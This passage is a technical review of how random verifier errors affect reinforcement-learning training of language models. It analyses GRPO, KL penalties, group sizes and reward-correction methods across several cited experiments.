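In the averaged model, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Under a cosine schedule, the second half of the run contributes 18% of that sum, and the last quarter about 2.5%. If noise halves the speed of learning, the noisy run ends where the clean run was after about 26% of its steps. With a constant learning rate, it would end where the clean run was halfway through.

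The schedule also makes the result harder to interpret. The curve flattens near the end because the learning rate is almost zero, whether or not the model has more to learn, so a flat curve is weak evidence of a plateau. Continuing the run at a learning rate of zero would change nothing, so the researcher has to train again with a longer schedule.

Another option is to estimate the ceiling from the shape of the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, fits S-shaped curves of performance against compute. Each fit estimates the ceiling separately from how efficiently training approaches it. If noise only delays training, fits to the clean and noisy runs should give the same ceiling.

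### The KL penalty

A KL penalty can lower the final score even with unlimited steps. Rad and colleagues add it to their equation for p, the probability of a wrong answer:

dp/dt = −η · C · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)² − β · p(1 − p) · [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

The first term is the effect of the reward. The factor C depends on how the model spreads its probability over different correct and wrong solutions. When C is 1, this term alone gives the equation for a single question without a penalty. The second term is the effect of the penalty, where β is the penalty's strength and p₀ is the value of p in the starting model. The difference in square brackets is zero when p equals p₀ and grows in size as p moves away from p₀.

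Training settles where the two terms cancel. If the starting model is right half the time, this happens at

log((1 − p)/p) = (η/β) · C · J · p(1 − p)/σ(p)

Rad and colleagues show that for any positive β there is exactly one such point, and that training moves towards it from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. When J is positive, this point lies between zero and p₀, and noise moves it closer to p₀.

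The table gives the accuracy at the balance point for a starting accuracy of 50% and C = 1. Rad and colleagues give the equation but not these figures, which were calculated separately by solving it numerically.

| FPR and FNR, each | J | Final accuracy, β/η = 0.1 | Final accuracy, β/η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 93% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 85% | 97.4% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 79% | 96.1% |

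With the stronger penalty, errors of 20% each way lower the final score by about eight points, and no amount of further training recovers them. A weaker penalty reduces the loss to about two points.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how the penalty enters the equation. Rad and colleagues give the push from the reward a factor of p²(1 − p)² and the pull from the penalty only p(1 − p), so the push fades faster as the model improves. If the gradient of the penalty acted on the model's scores in the same way as the gradient of the reward, both terms would carry the squared factor. At a β/η of 0.1 and errors of 20% each way, training would settle at less than one wrong answer in a million. Noise would still shift the balance, but the shift would be noticeable only with a much stronger penalty. The table is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

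Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, which combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of passes through the data. Those experiments do not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the fixed number of passes.

### More responses as a remedy

Rad and colleagues write that "additional compute can compensate for imperfect data label/reward signal". Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested this directly in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. They trained two small versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They flipped rewards at random and varied the FPR and the FNR separately, each from 0 to 50%.

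They added compute by using larger groups, with 8, 16 or 32 responses per question. This made 108 runs per model, one for each setting. Each run made one pass through the data, with a KL penalty of 0.01 and a learning rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up. They measured accuracy with the exact checker.

Larger groups raised accuracy at all noise levels, but a gap between clean and noisy training remained. In a formula Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the final scores, doubling the group size adds 3.4 points for the larger model and 6.2 for the smaller one. They conclude that more compute cannot remove the damage from a noisy verifier.

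The formula cannot support this conclusion because it adds the effects of group size and errors without a term that links them, so it predicts the same gap for every group size. It also describes the larger model badly at low noise. According to the formula, a verifier with error rates of about 14% each way would produce a model about eight points more accurate than a perfect verifier. This is probably because accuracy barely changes at low noise and drops steeply as noise approaches 50%, which a quadratic formula cannot follow. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also say that false negatives harm training however low their rate, but when there are no false positives, their formula predicts that accuracy rises until the FNR reaches 27%.

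A second, more informative set of runs used equal FPR and FNR and groups of 4 to 64 responses. The larger model with 30% errors and groups of 64 beat the same model with clean rewards and groups of four. The smaller model did the same with 40% errors. Sixteen times as many responses therefore made up for the noise, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that this happened "in many cases". They also note that the larger model stopped gaining from bigger groups when there was little noise, which gives noisy runs a chance to narrow the gap. These results support a narrower claim than the one in their abstract. At the same group size, a noisy run usually finished behind a clean one, but it could match a clean run that used far fewer responses.

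For the smaller model, the fitted formula is more plausible. It implies that making up the accuracy lost to errors of 20%, 30% and 40% each way would take groups roughly 2.2, 6.4 and 28 times as large. These factors are close to the corresponding values of 1/J², which are 2.8, 6.3 and 25. This calculation is not in the paper, and the agreement may be a coincidence. The factor of 28 is well outside the range of group sizes used to fit the formula, and the larger model's formula does not show the same pattern.

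Larger groups reduce the random part of each update and make it more likely that a group contains a correct response. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight contain a correct response, compared with 81% of groups of 32. The second benefit helps a clean run just as much, so it does little to narrow the gap between clean and noisy runs.

But larger groups of responses do not add any updates, so they cannot make up for the weaker average update. They also do not stop noise from shifting the balance between the reward and a KL penalty. Beyond some size, enlarging the groups is no longer the best use of extra samples. *IsoCompute Playbook*, a study of how best to divide a sampling budget, finds that the best number of responses per question rises with the budget and then levels off.

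Training for more steps would make up for a delay, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues did not vary the length of training. They chose a single pass because the training reward had flattened well before the end of preliminary runs at every noise level. If accuracy had also flattened, that would be evidence against a mere delay. But accuracy could have kept rising unnoticed, because the training reward rises by only J times the rise in accuracy. With 40% errors each way, a five-point improvement in accuracy raises the reward by one point, which is easy to miss in a noisy curve. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also report that runs with high error rates took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy, as expected if errors delay learning.

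Part of the benefit of larger groups was stability. When Mitsuhashi and colleagues used each run's best score instead of its last, the gain from doubling the group size fell from 3.4 to 2.1 points for the larger model and from 6.2 to 3.2 for the smaller one. So some runs with small groups had reached a better score and then lost it, which fits excess random movement better than a simple delay.

### Random flips on an arithmetic task

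Egashira and colleagues tested random errors on a task that involves adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They set the difficulty so that training with a perfect verifier would raise their models from about 20% correct to about 90%. The problems come from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates new ones without limit, so the model never sees the same question twice.

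They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Each step used 64 questions with four responses per question, and the learning rate followed a cosine schedule. They added either false positives or false negatives, at a rate of 20% or 50%. Afterwards they tested each model on 500 new problems, sampling 16 responses per problem. The table shows the share of correct responses.

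| Verifier | J | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 1.0 | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| FPR 20% | 0.8 | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| FNR 20% | 0.8 | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| FPR 50% | 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| FNR 50% | 0.5 | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random noise delays training without significantly affecting final performance. This fits the Qwen results, where the worst noisy run finished 3.4 points below clean training and kept about 95% of its gain.

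It fits OLMo much less well. Three of its noisy runs finished between 3.8 and 6.1 points behind the clean model, and the run with a false negative rate of 50% finished 13.5 points behind. In that run, 20.0% of the answers were wrong, more than three times the clean model's 6.5%. The run also solved fewer problems when given 16 attempts at each (87.0% against 96.2%), so it was not just less consistent. Gupta and Joshi accordingly list it as ending at a lower score.

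Qwen may have tolerated the noise better because it had less to learn. Before training, lowering its sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes responses less random, raised its score from 20.6% to 53.3%. The same change raised OLMo's score only from 16.2% to 28.3%, so OLMo's final score depended more on training.

Lower error rates than these can also have a small effect on real benchmark scores. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after clean GRPO training, 47.8% with 10% false negatives, and 46.8% with 10% false positives. Each figure is an average over three runs.

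With more training, the noisy OLMo runs might still have caught up with the clean one. The cosine schedule would have flattened the curves by step 500 in any case, so their shape can't rule this out or confirm it. But the results do contradict the simplest version of the delay explanation, in which J alone determines the speed of learning. If that were true, the two OLMo runs with a J of 0.5 would have ended at the same score, roughly the one the clean run had reached by step 130, but they ended 7.4 points apart.

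Egashira and colleagues trained a larger model, OLMo3-32B, for only 250 steps because of limited resources. The gap between the clean run and the delayed ones was larger there, which they attribute to the shorter training. Their explanation is plausible, but the model changed along with the number of steps. Training OLMo3-7B again with an FNR of 50% and a schedule several times as long would test more directly whether the model can recover the missing 13.5 points with more training.

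## Whether accepting wrong answers costs more than rejecting right ones

If the speed of learning depended only on J, equal rates of false positives and false negatives would do equal harm. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, the two runs with a J of 0.3 ended at 14.6% with only false positives and 16.0% with only false negatives. In other experiments, the order was reversed.

The equation that Rad and colleagues derived may explain why the results differ. It implies that false positives do more harm on questions the model usually gets wrong, while false negatives do more harm on questions it usually gets right. This is an interpretation of the equation, and Rad and colleagues do not make the prediction themselves.

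### Why the order depends on accuracy

The gap in average advantage between correct and wrong responses is J/σ(p), where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Two verifiers with the same J can produce very different values of σ(p).

Suppose the model gets 130 of 1,000 responses right. A strict verifier, with 70% false negatives and no false positives, accepts only 39 responses, all correct. A lenient verifier, with 70% false positives and no false negatives, accepts all 130 correct responses and 609 wrong ones, so only 18% of the responses it accepts are correct. In both cases, the average reward is 0.3 higher for a correct response than for a wrong one. But rewards are rarer under the strict verifier, so σ(p) is smaller, and dividing by it increases the difference more than under the lenient verifier.

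When the model gets 800 of 1,000 responses right, the lenient verifier has the advantage. It rejects only 60 responses, all of them wrong. The strict verifier rejects 760, of which 560 are correct.

The table gives the gap at three levels of accuracy. The columns for very large groups use J/σ(p), and those for groups of eight use the exact average over all possible groups.

| Accuracy | Perfect verifier, very large groups | Strict, very large groups | Lenient, very large groups | Strict, groups of eight | Lenient, groups of eight |
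|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.97 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 0.70 | 1.26 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The order reverses at an accuracy of exactly 50%, whatever the value of J. If a is the accuracy, the variance of the rewards under false negatives only, minus the variance under false positives only, is

J(1 − J)(2a − 1)

This is negative when a is below one half, so false negatives leave the rewards less spread out and the gap larger. More generally, if two verifiers have the same J, the one whose overall acceptance rate is further from 50% is better by this measure.

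### What small groups change

The difference between the two kinds of error is much smaller in groups of eight. At 13% accuracy, the strict verifier's gap is 2.3 times the lenient one's in very large groups, but only about 1.25 times in groups of eight. One reason is that the strict verifier rejects all eight responses in 73% of groups, and those groups produce no update. A perfect verifier would reject all eight in 33% of groups.

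*TinyV* (2025) documents this problem in a real rule-based checker. The study recorded the responses from a GRPO run with groups of eight and used a language model to find correct ones that the checker had rejected. Correcting these errors reduced the share of questions on which all eight responses were marked wrong, particularly early in training. The errors arose naturally rather than from random flips, but a false negative of either kind can leave a whole group without a reward.

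With small groups, the two verifiers also differ in how much random movement they add to the updates. At 13% accuracy, the lenient verifier gives mixed rewards in 91% of groups of eight, and the strict one in 27%. GRPO scales the advantages in every mixed group to the same overall spread, so the lenient verifier moves the model more than three times as often, for a smaller average gain. At high accuracy, the strict verifier causes the extra random movement. The more harmful verifier still switches at 50% accuracy, but in small groups more of the harm is random movement.

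### The explanation that Rad and colleagues give

Rad and colleagues attribute their result to their late-stage formulas, in which the error falls faster when there are no false negatives. By those formulas, the run with only false positives should have had the advantage, but it finished behind.

The late-stage formulas apply when the model gets almost everything right, but accuracy in these runs never got past 16%, so the gap at low accuracy is a better guide. In very large groups, it implies that the run with false negatives should start at 52% of the clean run's speed and the run with false positives at 23%. For the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, the figures are 33% and 27%. The actual gains were 40% and 23% of the clean run's gain, so the predicted order is right, but the exact calculation for groups of eight underestimates the difference.

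(The calculation treats every question as having an accuracy of 13%. A real model solves some questions often and others almost never, and false negatives can do more harm on the first kind even when the average is low.)

Rad and colleagues also warn that "false positives are especially dangerous", and say that a high false positive rate is often more damaging than a high false negative rate. Their evidence in the coding experiment is a single pair of settings, both with a weak model. The equation gives no reason to expect false positives to do more harm than false negatives in a model that already solves most of its training questions.

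### Other experiments with random flips

If the interpretation is right, false positives should do more harm than false negatives in experiments where accuracy stays below 50%, and less harm where accuracy is mostly above 50%. If a model's accuracy crosses 50% during training, which error does more harm should depend on how much of its learning happens below that level and how much above.

| Experiment | Model | Group size | Accuracy | More harmful error |
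|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, programming | Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 13% to 21% | False positives |
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8 | 29% to 45% in training | False positives |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 to 32 | Ends at about 40–53% | False positives |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 to 32 | Ends at about 61–68% | False negatives, slightly |
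| Egashira and colleagues, arithmetic | Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 21% to 86% | False positives, slightly |
| Egashira and colleagues, arithmetic | OLMo3-7B | 4 | 16% to 94% | False negatives at a rate of 50% |

The accuracies are for training without added errors, and those for GSM8K come from the fitted formulas. The first four rows fit the prediction. The last two are harder to judge because both models cross 50% accuracy but the order differs between them.

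#### Competition mathematics

*The Illusion of Diversity* contains the cleanest comparison at low error rates. It retrained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with one kind of error at a rate of 5% or 10%, using groups of eight responses, a constant learning rate and no KL penalty. The table shows averages over six benchmarks and three runs. VEPO, the paper's own method, is GRPO with a bonus for variety among accepted responses. Pass@32 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

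| Verifier | GRPO, accuracy | GRPO, pass@32 | VEPO, accuracy | VEPO, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 48.4% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 71.6% |
| FNR 5% | 48.2% | 69.8% | 50.3% | 71.2% |
| FNR 10% | 47.8% | 69.3% | 49.9% | 70.8% |
| FPR 5% | 47.6% | 68.9% | 49.6% | 70.4% |
| FPR 10% | 46.8% | 67.7% | 48.8% | 69.6% |

With GRPO, 10% false positives lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and 10% false negatives lowered it by 0.6. The clean GRPO runs had a standard deviation of about 0.46 points. If the noisy runs varied as much, the one-point difference between the two error types is unlikely to be chance, but the 0.6-point loss from false negatives could be.

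VEPO lost only slightly more accuracy than GRPO to false positives (1.8 points), even though in VEPO they also give wrong answers the variety bonus. This suggests that most of the damage came through the ordinary GRPO update.

The order fits the prediction because the model got most of its training responses wrong. The paper reports that 28.6% of VEPO's responses were correct in the first third of training and 45.1% in the last third. VEPO ended up slightly more accurate than GRPO, so GRPO's share was probably below 50% as well.

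The predicted size of the effect fits the results less well. At an accuracy of 28.6%, in groups of eight, 10% false negatives should weaken the average update by about 8%, and 10% false positives by about 13%. By the last third of training, the figures are 9% and 10%. Such a small difference may not explain why one loss is almost three times the other.

#### Grade-school mathematics

Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, and recommend reducing false negatives first. They report a similar trend for both models, but their formulas support that conclusion only for the larger one.

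For the larger model, the formula gives a final accuracy 2.3 points lower with 50% false negatives than with 50% false positives. For the smaller model, 50% false positives lower final accuracy by about 14 points and 50% false negatives by about 10. In the formulas for each run's best score, false negatives are also worse for the larger model, by about two points, and false positives are worse for the smaller model, by about one point.

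This matches the prediction, since the larger model was more accurate. But each setting had only one run, and the larger model's formula fits poorly at low noise. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also support their conclusion with the formula's highest value for the larger model, which occurs at 30% false positives and no false negatives. The highest value with false negatives alone is only 0.6 points lower, so this is weak evidence about which error is worse.

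They suggest that false negatives deprive the model of informative updates, whereas false positives add noise to the reward that can regularise training (discourage the model from fitting its training data too closely). The first claim is right for hard questions, where false negatives leave many groups without a reward. But that effect alone would make false negatives worse for the weaker model, and the formulas show the opposite.

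#### Arithmetic

In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, OLMo finished 7.4 points lower with 50% false negatives than with 50% false positives. The gap was still 5.8 points when the model had 16 attempts at each problem. At error rates of 20%, the two scores were half a point apart. Qwen did worse with false positives, by 1.3 points at 20% and 1.9 points at 50%.

The average update can hardly explain OLMo's large gap. In groups of four, the size Egashira and colleagues used, it separates correct from wrong responses by almost the same amount for both error types. With error rates of 50%, the two amounts differ by about 4% when the model is right 20% of the time, and by about 6% in the other direction when it is right 90% of the time.

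Random movement is a more likely cause. When a model answers 90% of problems correctly, a verifier that rejects half of the correct responses gives mixed rewards in 87% of groups of four, compared with 19% for one that accepts half of the wrong responses and 34% for a perfect one. So with false negatives, a model that has nearly mastered the task keeps receiving updates that make correct responses less likely. The falling learning rate limits the damage late in the run, but OLMo may have nearly mastered the task well before then.

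The same reasoning should apply to Qwen, which also finished with high accuracy. Qwen may even have spent less time below 50%, because making its responses less random raised its score above that level before any training. That should have made false negatives the worse error, so Qwen's result is weak evidence against the prediction. But the differences in Qwen's results are small enough to be chance. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three seeds and found that reward levels varied modestly between seeds.

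No experiment here isolates accuracy as the cause, because the models, tasks, group sizes, learning-rate schedules and KL penalties also differ. A direct test would train the same model on easy and hard questions separately, with each error type at the same J. Repeating the test with Dr. GRPO would show how much of the difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, although the random part of the updates would still differ between the two error types. Egashira and colleagues trained models with Dr. GRPO and report similar trends, but they give test scores only for their main algorithm.

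### Choosing between a strict and a lenient verifier

If errors are random, the choice between the two types of error should depend on how often the model solves its training questions, not on its benchmark score. On a question the model solves 5% of the time, accepting 10% of wrong answers weakens the average update about as much as rejecting 20% of right ones in groups of eight, or 68% in very large groups. On a question it solves 95% of the time, the same figures apply with the two error types swapped.

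A strict verifier is therefore the better choice for hard questions, even if it makes somewhat more mistakes overall. For example, a developer might require a program to pass additional tests, even though this means rejecting some correct programs. But if the verifier is so strict that it rejects every answer in nearly every group, the model has almost nothing to learn from, and the developer needs larger groups to get an occasional reward. For questions that the model usually solves, recovering wrongly rejected answers helps more than catching the last few false positives.

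Near 50% accuracy, the type of error hardly matters, so the verifier with the higher J is the better choice. A training set usually contains both easy and hard questions, and a single level of strictness won't suit them all equally well. GRPO already samples several responses per question, so a developer could in principle use them to get a rough estimate of each question's difficulty and adjust the strictness to match. None of these experiments tried this.

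The case for leniency on easy questions is also weaker for real verifiers, because a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that a lenient one accepts.

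## Correcting the update when the error rates are known

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can keep the verifier and adjust its rewards. Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. both developed such corrections and report that they recover accuracy lost to random errors. But if random errors only shorten the average update, a correction should achieve nothing that a higher learning rate wouldn't. The algebra mostly supports this, which makes the reported gains hard to explain.

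### The backward correction

The backward correction inverts the formula for the average reward. The observed reward r averages FPR + J · r*, so Cai and colleagues subtract the FPR and divide by J:

r̂ = (r − FPR) / J

The corrected reward r̂ equals the true reward on average, which makes it unbiased:

E[r̂ | r*] = (FPR + J · r* − FPR) / J = r*

Wang, Liu and Li used the same rescaling in earlier reinforcement learning work. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the rescaled reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. The verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, so the average reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

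Dividing by J also increases the variance of the corrected reward, which is FNR(1 − FNR)/J² for a correct response. The table shows the effect at four pairs of error rates that El Mansouri and colleagues tested.

| FPR | FNR | J | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Standard deviation for a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.60 | −0.40 | 0.92 |
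| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 1.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 5.00 |

In the last row, a correct response earns 6 or −4 with equal probability. The average is still 1, but the variance is about 77 times that of the first row.

The correction does not change how informative the reward is. At a J of 0.1, the average reward before the correction is 0.1 higher for correct responses than for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. After the correction, the difference is 1 and the standard deviation is about 5. Because both grow tenfold, it takes as many responses as before to tell correct responses from wrong ones.

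### What remains of it inside GRPO

Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean from the rewards but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes the constant FPR/J from the corrected rewards, so the backward correction only multiplies the advantages by 1/J, in every group and not just on average.

Under plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty, raising the learning rate from η to η/J would have the same effect as the correction. With a penalty of strength β, matching the correction also requires lowering the penalty to J · β, because the correction enlarges only the part of the update that comes from the reward.

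Adam largely cancels a constant factor on all the advantages, so the main remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty relative to the advantages. Cai and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a KL coefficient β of 0.001. At their J of 0.7, correcting mean-centred advantages would have little more effect than lowering β to 0.0007.

In standard GRPO, the correction has no effect. Dividing the rewards by J also divides their standard deviation by J, so J cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts three of eight responses, each accepted one gets an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected one −0.77, with or without the correction.

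El Mansouri and colleagues point this out and propose a remedy. They take the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part that the random flips contribute, and divide by the square root of what is left, which estimates the standard deviation of the true rewards. This division changes how much weight each question gets as well as the learning rate.

Small groups make this estimate unreliable. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, a group of eight with one accepted response gives an estimated variance of −0.09. The algorithm then has to substitute a small positive number, and that arbitrary number determines the size of the update.

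An earlier version of the paper by Cai and colleagues describes a backward correction followed by the usual division by the group's standard deviation. As described, this procedure would reproduce uncorrected GRPO. Where scaling is necessary, the current version uses a fixed or slowly updated value instead of the current batch's standard deviation.

### The forward correction

The forward correction leaves the reward alone and multiplies each response's gradient term g by a weight w:

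w = FNR − 1 if the verifier rejects the response

w = FNR if the verifier accepts it

Cai and colleagues chose these weights so that they average zero for correct responses:

E[w | correct] = FNR · (FNR − 1) + (1 − FNR) · FNR = 0

E[w | wrong] = (1 − FPR) · (FNR − 1) + FPR · FNR = −J

So on average the update ignores correct responses and makes wrong ones less likely. Because E[g] is zero, pushing wrong responses down has the same effect as pushing correct ones up:

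E[w · g] = −J · E[(1 − r*) · g] = J · E[r* · g] = J · ∇E[r*]

The average update follows the direction of the clean gradient. The FPR affects only the update's length, through the factor J, which Cai and colleagues note "can be absorbed into the learning rate". They therefore need to estimate only the FNR.

But the uncorrected update has exactly the same average, J times the clean gradient. The reason is that w is simply the observed reward minus a constant:

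w = r − (1 − FNR)

Subtracting any constant leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, so finding that direction doesn't require knowing the FNR either. If the algorithm also subtracts the group mean, as GRPO does, the constant cancels and the correction has no effect.

The constant does affect the random part of the update, and 1 − FNR is a good choice only for a model that is nearly always right. If the model again answers a quarter of its questions correctly, with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, the mean reward is 0.275, but the forward correction subtracts 0.8. This makes the squared weights about 2.4 times as large, on average, as subtracting the mean would.

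The earlier version of the paper also describes a form of this correction that would do harm, because it multiplies GRPO's finished advantages by the weights. A rejected response has a negative advantage and a negative weight, so the product is positive. In the group with three accepted responses and an FNR of 0.2, accepted responses would get +0.26 and rejected ones +0.62, so the update would favour the rejected ones. The description may have been wrong rather than the code. But both versions report the same average scores on real verifiers for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so it is unclear which procedure produced them.

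### Artificial errors in competition mathematics

In their main experiment, Cai and colleagues started with correct rewards and flipped them at random, with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, as well as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for one pass through DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on six benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), sampling 16 responses per problem.

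They plot the scores rather than tabulating them. They report that uncorrected noise lowered accuracy substantially compared with clean training, and that both corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy. The forward correction did as well as the backward one or slightly better.

They also tested what happens when the assumed error rates are wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the real rates fixed and varied one assumed rate at a time. The backward correction still worked when they underestimated the noise but got worse when they overestimated it. Neither error affected the forward correction much.

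The algebra predicts this if the corrections only change a scale and a constant. The assumed J ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, so the backward correction multiplied the rewards by between 1.25 and 1.67, whereas the correct multiplier for the true rates is 1.43. The larger multipliers gave worse results. A wrong FNR in the forward correction only shifts the constant.

### Losses outside mathematics

Cai and colleagues report that noisy training in mathematics also damaged a model's other abilities. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on four benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense.

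| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% | 55.0% | 28.4% |
| Clean rewards | 61.1% | 73.9% | 55.9% | 29.1% |
| Noisy rewards, uncorrected | 50.0% | 43.9% | 33.9% | 19.4% |
| Backward correction | 60.8% | 73.8% | 55.6% | 28.8% |
| Forward correction | 61.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 29.2% |

Slower learning cannot explain losses this large. A run that was only learning more slowly should score between the untrained model and the one trained with clean rewards, but this one scored 30 points below both on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have stopped giving its answers in a usable form, in which case the scores overstate how much knowledge it lost.

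A change of learning rate is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because the backward correction makes the reward's part of the update larger, which should worsen the damage from random movement. The change in normalisation is a more plausible explanation. If the uncorrected run divided by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, and the corrected runs did not, then the runs differed in two ways. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare false positives on questions the model can't solve, so dropping that step could protect the model even if the error rates were unknown.

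The evidence also comes from a single model, so it shows that random flips can accompany severe damage in one setup, but not that they usually do.

### Real verifiers

For real verifiers, Cai and colleagues had to estimate the FNR during training. They used a rule-based checker as the main verifier and assumed that it never accepts a wrong answer. At each step, they sent a random tenth of the rejected responses to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognise correct answers that rule-based checkers reject.

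Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 responses and rejects 624. TinyV then reviews about 62 of the rejected ones. If it overturns 10, the estimated number of false negatives is 10/0.1, or 100. The checker has therefore rejected about 100 of 500 correct responses, which gives an FNR of 20%. Cai and colleagues smooth this estimate over successive steps, so it updates as the model's answers change.

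The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV's reviews changed the rewards but nothing corrected the gradient.

| Verifier and method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 39.7% | 41.1% |
| Language model as judge | 27.0% | 32.1% | 29.6% |
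| Appeals | 30.1% | 40.1% | 39.3% |
| Forward correction | 33.7% | 42.5% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the rule-based checker by 2.0 to 2.8 points. For the smallest Qwen model, the reported uncertainties are 0.4 and 0.8 points, so the gain there is probably real. But it did not extend to pass@8, where the checker alone scored 42.6% and the correction 42.4%.

The theory behind the correction doesn't explain the gain. It assumes random errors, whereas a rule-based checker rejects the same formats every time. The forward correction fails when the errors come from wrong answer keys. Even with random errors, the correction only changes the constant that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. If it helps here, that's probably because the different constant or scaling happens to suit these runs.

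### Noise-corrected GRPO on small models

El Mansouri and colleagues provide a cleaner test. They applied the backward correction to Dr. GRPO, so their corrected and uncorrected updates differ only by the factor 1/J. They randomly flipped initially accurate rewards, keeping the FNR ten percentage points above the FPR. Each cell of the table gives accuracy without the correction, then with it. MATH is a set of competition problems.

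| Model and benchmark | Clean | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 48.4 → 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 60.1 → 70.6 | 59.8 → 71.0 | 53.0 → 68.5 | 50.2 → 54.7 | 35.0 → 38.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | – | 39.7 → 43.3 | – | 34.2 → 39.1 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | – | 51.0 → 51.7 | – | 52.6 → 53.0 | – |
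| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | – | 39.5 → 45.2 | – | 24.9 → 31.6 | – |

Without the correction, the losses that Gupta and Joshi cite range from 0.2 points (Llama-3.2-3B at a J of 0.3) to 30.7 points (Llama-3.2-1B at a J of 0.1). The correction raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. That is too consistent to be chance, so the factor 1/J evidently made a difference.

The sizes of the individual gains are less reliable. Llama-3.2-1B gained 10.4 points at a J of 0.8, where the correction enlarges the advantages by only a quarter. With the correction, it also beat clean training by about five points, although the correction can at best restore the clean update. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. It is at least as likely that runs of this model vary widely, or that its clean run would also have benefited from a larger step or a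 weaker KL penalty.

El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with standard GRPO show roughly how much scores vary by chance. One version corrects the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. This leaves the advantages unchanged, so its scores should differ from those of uncorrected GRPO only by chance. With one real reward model, it scored 72.8% and uncorrected GRPO scored 76.5%. El Mansouri and colleagues read this as proof that correcting the mean without adjusting the variance does harm, but by their own algebra it should have no effect. The full GRPO correction gained two to three points in each of three comparisons, which is less than this 3.7-point difference between equivalent runs.

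#### Estimated error rates

To correct for the errors of real reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates before training. They set aside 20% of the training questions, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the reward model's mistakes. One model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. Correcting Dr. GRPO with these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where another reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

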